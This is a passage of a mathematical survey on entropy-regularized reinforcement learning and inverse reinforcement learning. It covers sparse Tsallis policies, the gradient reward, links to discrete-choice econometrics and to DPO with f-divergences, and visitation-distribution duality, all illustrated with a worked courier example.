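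Lee and colleagues state that a closed-form policy exists only for q = 1, 2 and infinity, and Jeon and colleagues repeat this. The infinite case is just the original problem without a regularizer. But the list omits at least one useful case, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, worked out for language tasks. With the scale k = 1/q, the policy for any index above 1 is

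p(a) = max((q−1) z(a) − τ, 0)^(1/(q−1))

At q = 1.5 the exponent is 2. Once sorting has shown which actions have nonzero probability, requiring the probabilities to sum to one gives a quadratic equation in τ. For the courier at λ = 1, the solution is τ = −0.227, which gives the policy (0.529, 0.394, 0.077). This solution is as explicit as the sparsemax. Similarly, q = 4/3 gives a cubic equation and q = 5/4 a quartic, which have exact but complicated solutions.

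For a general index, Peters and colleagues find τ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. Twenty steps narrow the interval by a factor of about a million, so the lack of a formula is mostly an inconvenience when the agent has finitely many actions. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) still writes the general solution in terms of τ.

Papers also scale the entropy differently. Lee, Choi and Oh use k = 1/2, while Jeon and colleagues use k = 1 in their work on inverse reinforcement learning. At q = 2, doubling k has the same effect as doubling λ, so the courier's policy at λ = 1 becomes (0.517, 0.417, 0.067), which has no zeros. The q-exponential function that describes these policies has index 2 − q in Tsallis's original definition, so a sparse policy can have an index above 1 in one paper and below 1 in another.

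### A wider family

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, put these entropies into one family:

Ω(p) = −λ Σₐ p(a) φ(p(a))

The agent in effect receives a bonus of λφ(p(a)) whenever it takes action a. They require φ to be differentiable, never to increase, and to be zero at 1, so rarer actions earn at least as large a bonus and certain ones earn none. The function f(x) = xφ(x) must also be strictly concave. The optimal policy is then

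p(a) = max( g((μ − q(a))/λ), 0 )

where g is the inverse of the derivative f′ and μ is the one number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The conjugate is Ω*(q) = μ − λ Σₐ p(a)² φ′(p(a)). An action has probability zero when its value is at or below μ − λf′(0), so the regularizer is steep exactly when f′(0) is infinite.

Besides the entropies, the family includes exponential, cosine and sine functions. The table applies some of its members to the courier's choice.

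| φ(x) | Policy at λ = 1 | Ω* at λ = 1 | Highest λ at which she never takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon: −ln x | (0.449, 0.368, 0.183) | 1.80 | none |
| Tsallis, q = 1.5, k = 2/3: (4/3)(1 − √x) | (0.529, 0.394, 0.077) | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = 1/2: (1 − x)/2 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = 1: 1 − x | (0.517, 0.417, 0.067) | 1.41 | 0.8 |
| Exponential: e − eˣ | (0.447, 0.393, 0.160) | 2.03 | 0.54 |
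| Cosine: cos(πx/2) | (0.518, 0.452, 0.031) | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Sine: sin 1 − sin x | (0.544, 0.415, 0.041) | 1.27 | 0.88 |

A higher Ω* doesn't mean a better policy, because the bonuses differ in size. The ranking by sparsity also depends on the number of actions. When Li and colleagues solved a random process with ten actions per state, the cosine regularizer still gave some actions zero probability at temperatures just above 2, but the exponential and Tsallis regularizers no longer did. This is because the cosine is almost flat near zero. When ten actions each have a probability of about 0.1, one drops out once its value is roughly 0.04λ below the others with the cosine, 0.1λ with Tsallis entropy (q = 2, k = 1/2) and 0.22λ with the exponential.

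Li and colleagues found no closed form for the exponential and cosine policies and used a numerical solver. For e − eˣ, the inverse g can be written with the Lambert W function, but finding μ still requires a search. The range they allow for the sine regularizer, sin θ − sin θx with θ up to π/2, is too wide, because xφ(x) stops being concave once θ exceeds about 1.08. At θ = π/2 with three or more actions, Ω is not convex everywhere, so the uniqueness result doesn't apply. They did not include the sine regularizer in their experiments.

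Within this family, steepness also determines how the bound on the loss from regularization grows with the number of actions, n. The uniform policy gets the largest average bonus, λφ(1/n), so the earlier bound on the loss in the original problem becomes λφ(1/n)/(1−γ). Since φ(x) is f(x)/x and f(0) is zero, φ(1/n) approaches f′(0) as n grows. The bound therefore levels off if the regularizer is not steep and grows without limit if it is. With a thousand actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the bound is 5.0 for the sparsemax and 69.1 for the softmax.

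### Sparse and softmax policies in early experiments

Lee, Choi and Oh tested this difference in 2017 on a simulated unicycle that had to reach one point and avoid another. As they divided its possible movements into more discrete actions, the loss from the softmax grew logarithmically, while the loss from the sparsemax levelled off. With 25 actions, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 increased the share of actions with nonzero probability from 0.24 to 0.99 under the sparsemax. They report an increase from 0.79 to 1.00 under the softmax, but softmax probabilities are never zero, so the lower figure must come from numerical rounding.

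They then trained 27 variants of deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network, on two simulated control tasks. The variants combined three ways of exploring, three update rules and three temperatures. On the easier task, balancing a pendulum, four of the best five variants used sparsemax exploration. On the harder one, moving a robot arm to a target, sparsemax exploration did slightly better than ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. No variant with softmax exploration made the top five. Each result was an average of only three runs.

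In 2019 Li and colleagues compared four regularizers on four Atari games, choosing the best of three temperatures for each. Shannon entropy did worse than the other three in every game except Breakout. The cosine regularizer did best in Alien and Seaquest, and Tsallis entropy did best in Boxing. Shannon entropy was the least sensitive to the temperature λ. In Breakout, the other three failed to converge when λ was too small or too large.

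Li and colleagues found that Tsallis entropy outperformed Shannon entropy on four simulated robots at equal temperatures. Sparsity can't explain this result, because their policies were transformed Gaussians, which give every permitted action some density. Comparing the two at equal temperatures is also unfair, because the penalties differ in size. At λ = 1, the courier loses 0.08 of expected reward under the sparsemax and 0.238 under the softmax, but lowering the softmax's λ to 0.26 reduces its loss to 0.08.

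Leaving actions out can also hurt learning, because an agent that wrongly estimates an action as poor and gives it zero probability gets no new evidence to correct the mistake. Lee and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that sparsemax may lead to a suboptimal policy for this reason, and proposed adjusting the index to the task.

### Recent uses

The many-actions problem is extreme for language models, which choose among all the tokens in their vocabulary at each step. *TRE* (2026) compared training with and without a Shannon entropy bonus. In both domains tested, a mild bonus helped for short outputs and hurt as the permitted length grew. The bonus encourages randomness over the whole vocabulary at every step, and a longer output gives more chances for a bad token. This is evidence against spreading probability over every token, as the softmax does, but it does not show that a sparse regularizer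 would do better.

Non-Shannon entropies are now also used in attention, which sets how much weight a network gives each earlier token. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* uses the Tsallis family so that irrelevant tokens in a long text can have a weight of exactly zero. In *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) survey such uses alongside those in reinforcement learning and argue that models should learn the index from data. They also released a library, qjax, that treats the index as a trainable parameter.

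## The closed-form reward and its derivation

Geist and colleagues gave a general formula for a reward that makes a known policy optimal, but it requires information that an observer rarely has. Jeon and colleagues turned it into a formula that needs only the policy, the regularizer and its gradient.

### Working backwards from action values

Let π be the policy to explain. Suppose an observer has some table q, with one number for each state and action, such that π(·|s) = ∇Ω*(q(s,·)) in every state. In other words, π would be the greedy policy if the entries of q were the action values. Then π is the unique optimal policy under the reward

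r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ E[Ω*(q(s′,·))]

To prove this, let v(s) = Ω*(q(s,·)). By construction, the reward satisfies r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] = q(s,a), so q contains the action values implied by v. Applying the optimality operator to v therefore gives Ω*(q(s,·)), which is v(s). So v is the operator's fixed point, the optimal regularized value, and its greedy policy is π. Geist and colleagues mistakenly print s instead of s′ in the last term of their formula, and Jeon and colleagues correct this.

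With the courier's true action values, the formula returns her true rewards. Road B is worth 0.8 and leads to a stop worth 0.5, so its reward is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. An observer who sees only her choices doesn't know these values, but any other q with the same greedy policy also gives a valid reward. For example, adding 1 to q at the second stop raises the reward there to 1.5 and lowers the reward of road B to −0.55, but her choices at the depot stay the same.

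Geist and colleagues call their result "not very practical", and Jeon and colleagues point out two obstacles to using the formula. Computing the expectation over next states requires the transition probabilities, which an observer may not know. The observer also needs a q that ∇Ω* maps to π, and for many regularizers ∇Ω* has no closed form to invert.

Shannon entropy avoids both problems. With q = λ ln π, exp(q/λ) equals π, which sums to one over the actions, so Ω*(q) is zero in every state. The next-state term disappears and the reward is λ ln π(a|s).

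### Choosing q and removing the next-state term

For other regularizers, Jeon and colleagues take q to be the gradient of Ω at π. The definition of the Bregman divergence can be rearranged to give, for any distribution p,

⟨p, ∇Ω(π)⟩ − Ω(p) = ⟨π, ∇Ω(π)⟩ − Ω(π) − D_Ω(p‖π)

Only the divergence on the right depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = π. The policy π is therefore greedy for q = ∇Ω(π), and the maximum is

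Ω*(∇Ω(π)) = ⟨π, ∇Ω(π)⟩ − Ω(π)

This gives the required q and the value Ω*(q) without a formula for Ω* or its gradient. The gradient of Ω must be finite at π, so if the regularizer is steep, π must give every action positive probability.

Potential shaping removes the dependence on the transition probabilities. For any function Φ of the state, called a potential, it replaces the reward with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

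Jeon and colleagues adapt the 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves optimal policies in ordinary MDPs. Let v be the optimal regularized value under r, with action values q, and try v − Φ as the value under r̃. The action values it implies are

r̃(s,a) + γ E[v(s′) − Φ(s′)] = q(s,a) − Φ(s)

because the two next-state potentials cancel. Within a state, these differ from q by the same amount for every action. Such a shift moves Ω* by that amount and leaves the greedy policy unchanged. The optimality operator therefore returns v(s) − Φ(s), so v − Φ is the optimal value under r̃, and the optimal policy is the same as before.

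The potentials cancel only if the shaping term includes γ. One version of the lemma in Jeon and colleagues' paper omits it, but their 2021 talk gives the correct form. In the courier's trip, let Φ be 1 at the second stop and 0 elsewhere. The correct form adds 0.9 to the reward of road B and subtracts 1 at the second stop, which discounts to 0.9 at the depot, so road B is still worth 0.8. Without γ, road B gains 1 and loses 0.9, so its value rises to 0.9. Under Shannon entropy with λ = 1, the courier would then take road B on 39.1% of trips instead of 36.8%.

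### The gradient reward

Now take the reward from Geist and colleagues' formula with q = ∇Ω(π), and shape it with the potential Φ(s) = Ω*(q(s,·)). The shaping adds γ E[Ω*(q(s′,·))], which is exactly what the formula had subtracted. What remains is q(s,a) − Ω*(q(s,·)), or

t(s,a;π) = ∇Ω(π(·|s))(a) − ⟨π(·|s), ∇Ω(π(·|s))⟩ + Ω(π(·|s))

This is the gradient reward. It contains neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor, and computing it in one state requires only the policy in that state.

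The courier's sparsemax policy, (0.6, 0.4, 0) at λ = 1, illustrates both steps. At this temperature, the gradient of the regularizer equals the policy, so q = (0.6, 0.4, 0) at the depot and q = 1 in every state with only one action. The conjugate is 0.76 at the depot and 1 elsewhere. Before shaping, the three roads have rewards of −0.3, −0.5 and −0.9, and the courier receives 0.1 at every later step, even after the trip has ended. Shaping adds 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14 at the depot and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every later step. The rewards become −0.16, −0.36 and −0.76 at the depot and zero afterwards.

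Jeon and colleagues identify t as an advantage function, which is an action value minus the value of the state. Under the reward t, the optimal regularized value is zero in every state because shaping has subtracted all of it. The optimal action values therefore equal t.

If π is optimal for the agent's original reward and gives every action positive probability, the action values for that reward equal ∇Ω(π) plus a constant in each state. Subtracting the state value removes the constant, so the gradient reward t is also the optimal advantage function for the original reward.

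The advantages t average to Ω(π) under π, rather than to zero as ordinary advantages do, because the state value includes the penalty. For Shannon entropy, Ω(π) is minus λ times the policy's entropy, and every entry of t is zero or negative.

### A direct proof from the Bregman divergence

Jeon and colleagues also prove that t is a solution without using Bellman operators. Suppose that the reward is t(s,a;π_E), where π_E is the expert's policy, and that an agent follows some other policy π. In any state, its expected reward minus its penalty is

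⟨π, ∇Ω(π_E)⟩ − ⟨π_E, ∇Ω(π_E)⟩ + Ω(π_E) − Ω(π)

This is −D_Ω(π‖π_E). Adding up over the whole process, with i for the step number, gives

J_Ω(t, π) = −E_π[ Σᵢ γⁱ D_Ω(π(·|sᵢ)‖π_E(·|sᵢ)) ]

The return is zero when the agent copies the expert and negative for any policy that differs from the expert's in a state it visits. The expert's policy is therefore optimal, and its shortfall in the IRL objective is zero.

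Maximizing the regularized return under t is thus a form of imitation, and the regularizer determines how heavily t penalizes each deviation from the expert's policy. The sum runs over the states that the learner visits, some of which the expert may not visit. The learner is still compared with the expert in those states, so computing t there requires knowing what the expert would do.

At λ = 1, the courier's gradient rewards under Shannon entropy are (−0.80, −1.00, −1.70). If she picks a road uniformly at random, her average reward is −1.167 and her entropy bonus is 1.099, for a total of −0.068. The KL divergence of the uniform policy from her best policy is 0.068. Under her original rewards, the uniform policy scores 1.732, which is also 0.068 below the best possible 1.800. The shortfall is the same because shaping changes every policy's return from the depot by the same amount.

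### Derivatives outside the simplex

The gradient of Ω is ambiguous because Ω is defined only for probabilities that sum to one. A partial derivative changes one probability and holds the others fixed, which breaks that condition, so its value depends on how one extends Ω to vectors with other sums.

For negative Shannon entropy, the usual extension λ Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) has gradient λ(ln p(a) + 1). Subtracting λ(Σₐ p(a) − 1), which is zero for every probability distribution, gives another extension of the same regularizer, with gradient λ ln p(a).

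The gradient reward t is the same for every differentiable extension of Ω. Any two extensions agree on the simplex, so they have the same slope whenever probability moves from one action to another. Their gradients can therefore differ only by a constant c added to every entry. This constant cancels in t, which subtracts the gradient's mean under π from the gradient. The remaining term, Ω(π), uses only the regularizer's value on the simplex.

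### The formula for a family of regularizers

The gradient reward has a simpler form for the family that Li, Yang and Zhang studied, Ω(p) = −λ Σₐ p(a) φ(p(a)). With f(x) = xφ(x), the partial derivative with respect to p(a) is −λf′(p(a)). Substituting this into t, Jeon and colleagues get

t(s,a;π) = −λ { f′(π(a|s)) − Σ_b π(b|s) [ f′(π(b|s)) − φ(π(b|s)) ] }

The sum over b, called the reward baseline, is the same for every action in a state. Since f′(x) = φ(x) + xφ′(x), the baseline equals Σ_b π(b|s)² φ′(π(b|s)), which also appears in the formula for Ω*.

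In this family, recovering a reward can be easier than finding a policy. The policy formula contains the unknown number μ, which can require a numerical search. The reward formula doesn't need μ because the observed probabilities already sum to one.

For Shannon entropy, φ(x) = −ln x and f′(x) = −ln x − 1, so the baseline is −1 and

t(s,a;π) = λ ln π(a|s)

At λ = 1 this is log π, which Jeon and colleagues note was already the target reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an earlier algorithm. For Tsallis entropy with index q and scale k, f′(x) = qφ(x) − k. If T is the policy's average value of φ, its Tsallis entropy, then the baseline is (q−1)T − k and

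t(s,a;π) = λ { (q−1)T − qφ(π(a|s)) }

With q = 2 and k = 1/2, the reward becomes λ(π(a|s) − ½ − ½ Σ_b π(b|s)²). The difference in reward between two actions in the same state then corresponds to the difference in their probabilities, rather than to their ratio as under Shannon entropy.

A courier splits her trips in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Without a regularizer, any reward that makes this split optimal makes every other split optimal too. The gradient reward for a regularized problem makes her split the only optimal one. The table gives her gradient rewards at the depot for λ = 1.

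| Regularizer | Road A | Road B | Road C | A–B gap ÷ B–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 | 1.26 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = 1/2 | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.49 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | −0.83 | −1.55 | −1.84 | 2.48 |
| Cosine | −0.51 | −1.04 | −1.22 | 2.97 |

All four rewards rank the roads in the same order, but they differ in how large the reward gap between A and B is relative to the gap between B and C. Changing the temperature can't remove this difference, because λ multiplies both gaps by the same factor. Her choices at the depot alone can't show which regularizer is right, since each one fits them exactly.

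For continuous actions, Jeon and colleagues prove the same result with probability densities and integrals. The baseline is then usually hard to compute, but it has a closed form for Tsallis entropy when the policy is Gaussian with independent components. Far from the average action, the reward for a Gaussian policy falls quadratically without limit under Shannon entropy, but under Tsallis entropy with q = 2 it levels off because the density approaches zero.

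### Comparing the recovered rewards with the true values

The courier's true action values at the depot are (1, 0.8, 0.1). Under Shannon entropy at λ = 1, the gradient rewards are the logarithms of her softmax probabilities, (−0.80, −1.00, −1.70). These equal the true values minus the state value of 1.80, so the observer recovers the differences in value between all three roads.

The gradient reward does not recover how road B's value accumulates over time. In the original problem, the courier receives 0.35 when she takes road B and 0.5 at the second stop. Under t, she receives −1.00 when she takes road B and nothing afterwards. Both rewards lead to the same choices on the current roads, but they may not if the roads change.

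Under Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = 1/2, the state value is 1.16:

| | Road A | Road B | Road C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient reward | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.76 |
| True action value minus 1.16 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −1.06 |

The two rewards agree on roads A and B, but the gradient reward for road C is 0.30 too high. Both make (0.6, 0.4, 0) the optimal policy, so an observer who sees only that policy cannot conclude that road C's true reward is −0.76.

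### The same inversion in econometrics

Economists worked on a version of this inverse problem long before the theory of regularized MDPs, and they explained variation in choices differently. In a dynamic discrete-choice model, a person always takes the action that is best for her, but the value of each action includes a random shock that only she can see, so her choices look random to the researcher.

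Let w(a) be the value of action a without its shock ε(a). The person's expected value before she sees the shocks is the social surplus function,

G(w) = E[ maxₐ (w(a) + ε(a)) ]

The Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, from the late 1970s, states that the gradient of G gives the choice probabilities, just as the gradient of Ω* gives the regularized policy. *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models* (Chiong, Galichon and Shum, 2016) uses the subgradients of the convex conjugate G* to map the choice probabilities back to the values w. Subgradients generalize the gradient to functions with kinks. G therefore corresponds to Ω*, and G* to Ω.

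In the most common model, the shocks are independent and have a type I extreme-value distribution. G is then the log-sum-exp function plus Euler's constant, about 0.577, and G* is negative Shannon entropy minus the same constant. The recovered values are ln p(a) plus any constant, which Chiong and colleagues fix by requiring G(w) = 0. The gradient reward is normalized in the same way, since Ω*(t) = 0. For the courier's softmax policy, Chiong and colleagues' convention gives (−1.38, −1.58, −2.28). These values are t minus 0.577 because the shocks have a positive average.

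This solution is provably unique if every action has positive probability and the differences between shocks can take any value. For shock distributions without a closed-form G*, a linear program with the same structure as a classic problem of matching two groups of people approximates the inverse. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes a similar calculation for consumer demand, which recovers each product's average appeal from its market share.

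Hotz and Miller (1993) had already proved in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* that choice probabilities determine the differences between action values. They wanted to save computation. The usual methods re-solved the whole decision problem for every trial set of parameters, much as a naive IRL method does for every trial reward. Hotz and Miller instead estimated choice probabilities from the data and used them, along with transition probabilities and payoffs, to rebuild the values.

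They illustrate the idea with couples deciding when to end childbearing by sterilization. The decision is irreversible, so its value doesn't depend on any later choice. With extreme-value shocks, the value of still having the choice next year equals the value of sterilization then, minus the log of the probability that the couple will choose it, plus Euler's constant. The researcher therefore needs only next year's choice probabilities, not those for the rest of the couple's life. Under Shannon entropy, the same relation holds for every action without Euler's constant: v(s) = q(s,a) − λ ln π(a|s).

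Economists often want the payoff in each period, for example to predict how people would respond to a new policy. The gradient reward isn't enough for this because it combines present and future consequences. In the model that Chiong and colleagues use, the payoff is w(a) minus the discounted expected value of G in the next state, which has the same form as Geist and colleagues' formula. Economists therefore estimate the transition probabilities, which Jeon and colleagues avoided doing.

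A random-shock model can also be written as a problem with a penalty. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) proves that choosing among actions with continuous shocks that can take any value is equivalent to choosing a distribution over actions without shocks. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) starts from the penalty and derives the gradient relation from convex duality alone, without using shocks. The penalty approach can also describe people who never take some actions, which is impossible with shocks that can take any value because they make every action the best one some of the time.

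### Rewards relative to a reference policy

Developers of language models use the same inversion to train models on human preferences. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the process ends after one step, so the action value equals the reward. The penalty measures how far the model's policy π is from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training.

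Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, consider penalties of the form λD_f, where

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σₐ π_ref(a) f(π(a)/π_ref(a))

is an f-divergence. Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, separate from the f in the previous family. When the penalty is differentiated with respect to π(a), the factor π_ref(a) cancels and λf′(π(a)/π_ref(a)) remains. If every response has positive probability, the optimality condition gives

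r(a) = λf′(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + c

where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. The gradient reward is the version in which c makes Ω* zero.

With f(u) = u ln u, the penalty is λ times the KL divergence of π from π_ref, which this literature calls the reverse KL divergence. The gradient reward is then λ ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)). For the courier with reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and λ = 1, the optimal policy (0.605, 0.297, 0.098) gives rewards of (0.19, −0.01, −0.71). These rewards equal her true action values minus the conjugate, which is 0.81.

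Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, applies this formula to data in which people compare two responses. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the formula is substituted for each reward, the constant c cancels because it is the same for two responses to the same prompt. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

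Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other divergences. They first wrote the optimal policy with a normalizing constant Z that multiplies the probabilities. That works for reverse KL, where adding a constant to the reward has the same effect as rescaling the probabilities. For other divergences, Z ends up inside f′ and doesn't cancel. They therefore treated the requirement that probabilities sum to one as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which adds a constant to the reward.

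The table shows the reward gaps that different divergences imply for the same policy and reference as before, again with λ = 1.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Limit of f′(u) as u → 0 | A–B gap | B–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ln u + 1 | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞ | 0.18 | 1.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln(2u/(1+u)) | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | −2 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

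Forward KL implies the largest reward gap between roads B and C. It heavily penalizes making an option much rarer than it was under the reference policy, so only a large difference in reward can explain why the courier cut road C from 20% of trips to 10%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, 67.2%, but the least varied responses. Jensen-Shannon divergence was almost as accurate, at 66.8%, and its responses were slightly more varied. Forward KL had the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3%. Developers can use these figures to choose a penalty, but the figures don't show which recovered reward is closest to what the raters value.

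The theorem behind the method requires π_ref to give every response positive probability, f′ to be invertible, and zero to lie outside the domain of f′. The KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences meet the last two conditions, and their penalties are steep enough near zero probability that the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. The chi-squared divergence does not meet the last condition. If a response has zero probability, the formula for its reward can include an unknown term that differs between responses and so doesn't cancel when they are compared. With a uniform reference over n actions, the chi-squared divergence is n Σₐ π(a)² − 1. Apart from its scale and an added constant, this is the Tsallis regularizer that gave road C a reward of −0.76.

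## The same duality in terms of visitation distributions

The gradient reward t was derived one state at a time. The same reward results from treating the whole process as a single optimization problem over the visitation distribution d instead of the policy. Rewards then correspond to visitation distributions much as action values correspond to policies within a state.

### Choosing visits instead of actions

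The expected return is a complicated function of the policy, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on the probabilities of all the earlier choices. But it is linear in d, because (1−γ) times the return equals ⟨r, d⟩, the sum of r(s,a) d(s,a) over all states and actions. The resulting linear-programming approach to MDPs goes back to at least 1960, as Nachum and Dai (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*.

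Not every distribution over state-action pairs is possible. The courier, for example, can't reach the second stop without taking road B. Let ν(s) = Σₐ d(s,a) be the total weight of state s, and let P₀ be the distribution of starting states. A non-negative table d is the visitation distribution of some policy exactly when every state s′ satisfies the flow constraint

ν(s′) = (1−γ) P₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

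The right-hand side adds the starts in s′ to the arrivals from elsewhere. For the courier, the weights of the three roads must sum to 0.1, the second stop must have 0.9 times the weight of road B, and the finished trip must have the remaining weight. We write 𝒟 for the set of all such tables.

Dividing d(s,a) by the state weight ν(s) recovers the policy, π_d(a|s) = d(s,a)/ν(s). Policies and visitation distributions therefore correspond one-to-one, provided that ν(s) is positive in every state. If the agent never reaches a state, d does not determine the policy there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the uniform policy in such states, which they call an arbitrary choice.

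The penalty becomes the expected regularizer of the policy that d induces:

Ω̄(d) = Σ_s ν(s) Ω(π_d(·|s))

The regularized objective is then (1−γ) J_Ω(r, π) = ⟨r, d_π⟩ − Ω̄(d_π). With Shannon entropy, Ω̄ is the negative conditional entropy of the action given the state. For the courier's mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and λ = 1, the objective is 0.076 + 0.103 = 0.179, a tenth of her earlier score of 1.790. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this form to study how closely the regularized problem approximates the original one.

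### The optimal return as a conjugate

Maximizing a linear function minus a convex one is what a convex conjugate does. Jeon and colleagues therefore write

Ω̄*(r) = max over d in 𝒟 of { ⟨r, d⟩ − Ω̄(d) } = (1−γ) max_π J_Ω(r, π)

Ω̄* takes the whole table of rewards as its argument, whereas Ω* took the action values of a single state. The courier's best return of 1.800 corresponds to Ω̄*(r) = 0.180.

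As with Ω*, the gradient is the unique maximizer, so ∇Ω̄*(r) is the optimal visitation distribution d_*. Under the courier's best policy, the second stop has weight 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.033. Paying her 0.01 more there raises Ω̄* by 0.00033 and her return by 0.0033.

### The gradient of the penalty

Going from d back to a reward requires the gradient of Ω̄. Increasing d(s,a) slightly has two effects on the term ν(s) Ω(π_d(·|s)). It adds weight to the state, which contributes Ω(π_d(·|s)). It also shifts the induced policy towards a, because

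∂π_d(b|s)/∂d(s,a) = (1{a = b} − π_d(b|s)) / ν(s)

Multiplying this by ν(s) and the partial derivatives of Ω, then summing over b, cancels the state weight and leaves ∇Ω(π_d)(a) − ⟨π_d, ∇Ω(π_d)⟩. The two contributions add up to

∂Ω̄(d)/∂d(s,a) = ∇Ω(π_d(·|s))(a) − ⟨π_d(·|s), ∇Ω(π_d(·|s))⟩ + Ω(π_d(·|s)) = t(s,a;π_d)

This is Lemma 3 of Jeon and colleagues. The gradient reward is thus the marginal penalty per unit of visits to a state-action pair. For example, raising road A's weight in the courier's mix from 0.05 to 0.051 changes Ω̄ by −0.00069, or about −0.69 per unit, which matches road A's t of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

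The formula requires ν(s) > 0. If a state is unvisited, starting to visit it changes Ω̄ at a rate, per unit of visitation, equal to Ω of the policy the agent adopts there. The slope therefore depends on the direction, and Ω̄ generally has no gradient at such a point.

Scaling d by any positive constant leaves the induced policy unchanged and scales Ω̄ by the same constant, so ⟨∇Ω̄(d), d⟩ = Ω̄(d). The expert's expected reward under t therefore equals the penalty, and its regularized return is zero.

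### The inverse problem as a supporting plane

In terms of visits, (1−γ) times the bracket in the IRL objective is

min over d in 𝒟 of { Ω̄(d) − Ω̄(d_E) − ⟨r, d − d_E⟩ }

where d_E is the expert's visitation distribution. The minimum can't exceed zero, because d = d_E already gives zero. Geometrically, r is the slope of a plane through the graph of Ω̄ at d_E, and the minimum measures how far the graph dips below that plane. A reward explains the expert exactly when the graph never dips below it.

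The tangent plane has this property if Ω̄ is convex. Its slope is ∇Ω̄(d_E) = t(·,·;π_E). With this slope as the reward, the expression in braces becomes the Bregman divergence D_Ω̄(d‖d_E), which is never negative and is zero at d = d_E. The minimum is therefore zero, so t attains the best possible value.

Rearranging the objective gives ⟨r, d_E⟩ − Ω̄*(r) − Ω̄(d_E), where Ω̄* is the conjugate that reinforcement learning computes. Only the first two terms depend on r, so IRL maximizes them over r, which computes the conjugate of Ω̄* at d_E. Conjugating a closed convex function twice returns the original function, so the maximum of those two terms is Ω̄(d_E) and the best value of the whole objective is again zero.

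### Closing the gap in strict convexity

Jeon and colleagues wanted to claim that an agent with reward t minimizes a Bregman divergence between its own visitation distribution and the expert's. This requires Ω̄ to be strictly convex, which they noted is not guaranteed by strict convexity of Ω. They could cite proofs for only two regularizers, Shannon entropy (Ho and Ermon) and Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = 1/2 (Lee, Choi and Oh). Their direct proof that t is a solution is unaffected, because it compares policies state by state. But the claim about visitation distributions remained open for every other regularizer, including the exponential and cosine ones.

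Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that Ω̄ inherits convexity and strict convexity from Ω. The average of two visitation distributions induces a policy that, in each state, averages the two original policies, weighted by how often each visits that state. If one courier took road B three times as often as another, her choices at the second stop would count three times as much. Because Ω is convex, the penalty at this weighted average is at most the weighted average of the two penalties. Multiplying this bound by the state's weight in the averaged distribution and summing over states shows that Ω̄ is convex.

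The strict convexity of Ω̄ depends on the flow constraints, although the proof is worded for arbitrary non-negative tables. Ω̄ is linear between two tables that have the same policy but different state weights. 𝒟 contains no such pair, because two policies that start from the same distribution and agree in every state they both visit will reach the same states equally often, and so have the same visitation distribution. Any two different members of 𝒟 must therefore disagree in some state that both visit, which makes the inequality strict.

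The direct proof by Jeon and colleagues was already close to this result. Substituting t into the divergence gives

D_Ω̄(d‖d_E) = Σ_s ν(s) D_Ω(π_d(·|s)‖π_E(·|s))

which is (1−γ) times the discounted sum of policy divergences in their proof. Each term is non-negative, and a function whose Bregman divergence is never negative is convex. Neu and colleagues had used this route in 2017 to prove convexity for Shannon entropy.

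Strict convexity also matters when the agent faces a limit on its visits, such as a safety constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 1, where the agent may take the better action at most 75% of the time. Without a regularizer, the penalty that enforces the limit is 1. Subtracting it from the better action's reward makes both rewards 0, so every policy becomes optimal, including those that break the limit. With Shannon entropy at λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.45, which reduces the better action's reward to 0.55. The only optimal policy then takes that action 75% of the time. An unconstrained problem with a modified reward can thus reproduce the constrained behaviour exactly.

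### How strongly the penalty curves

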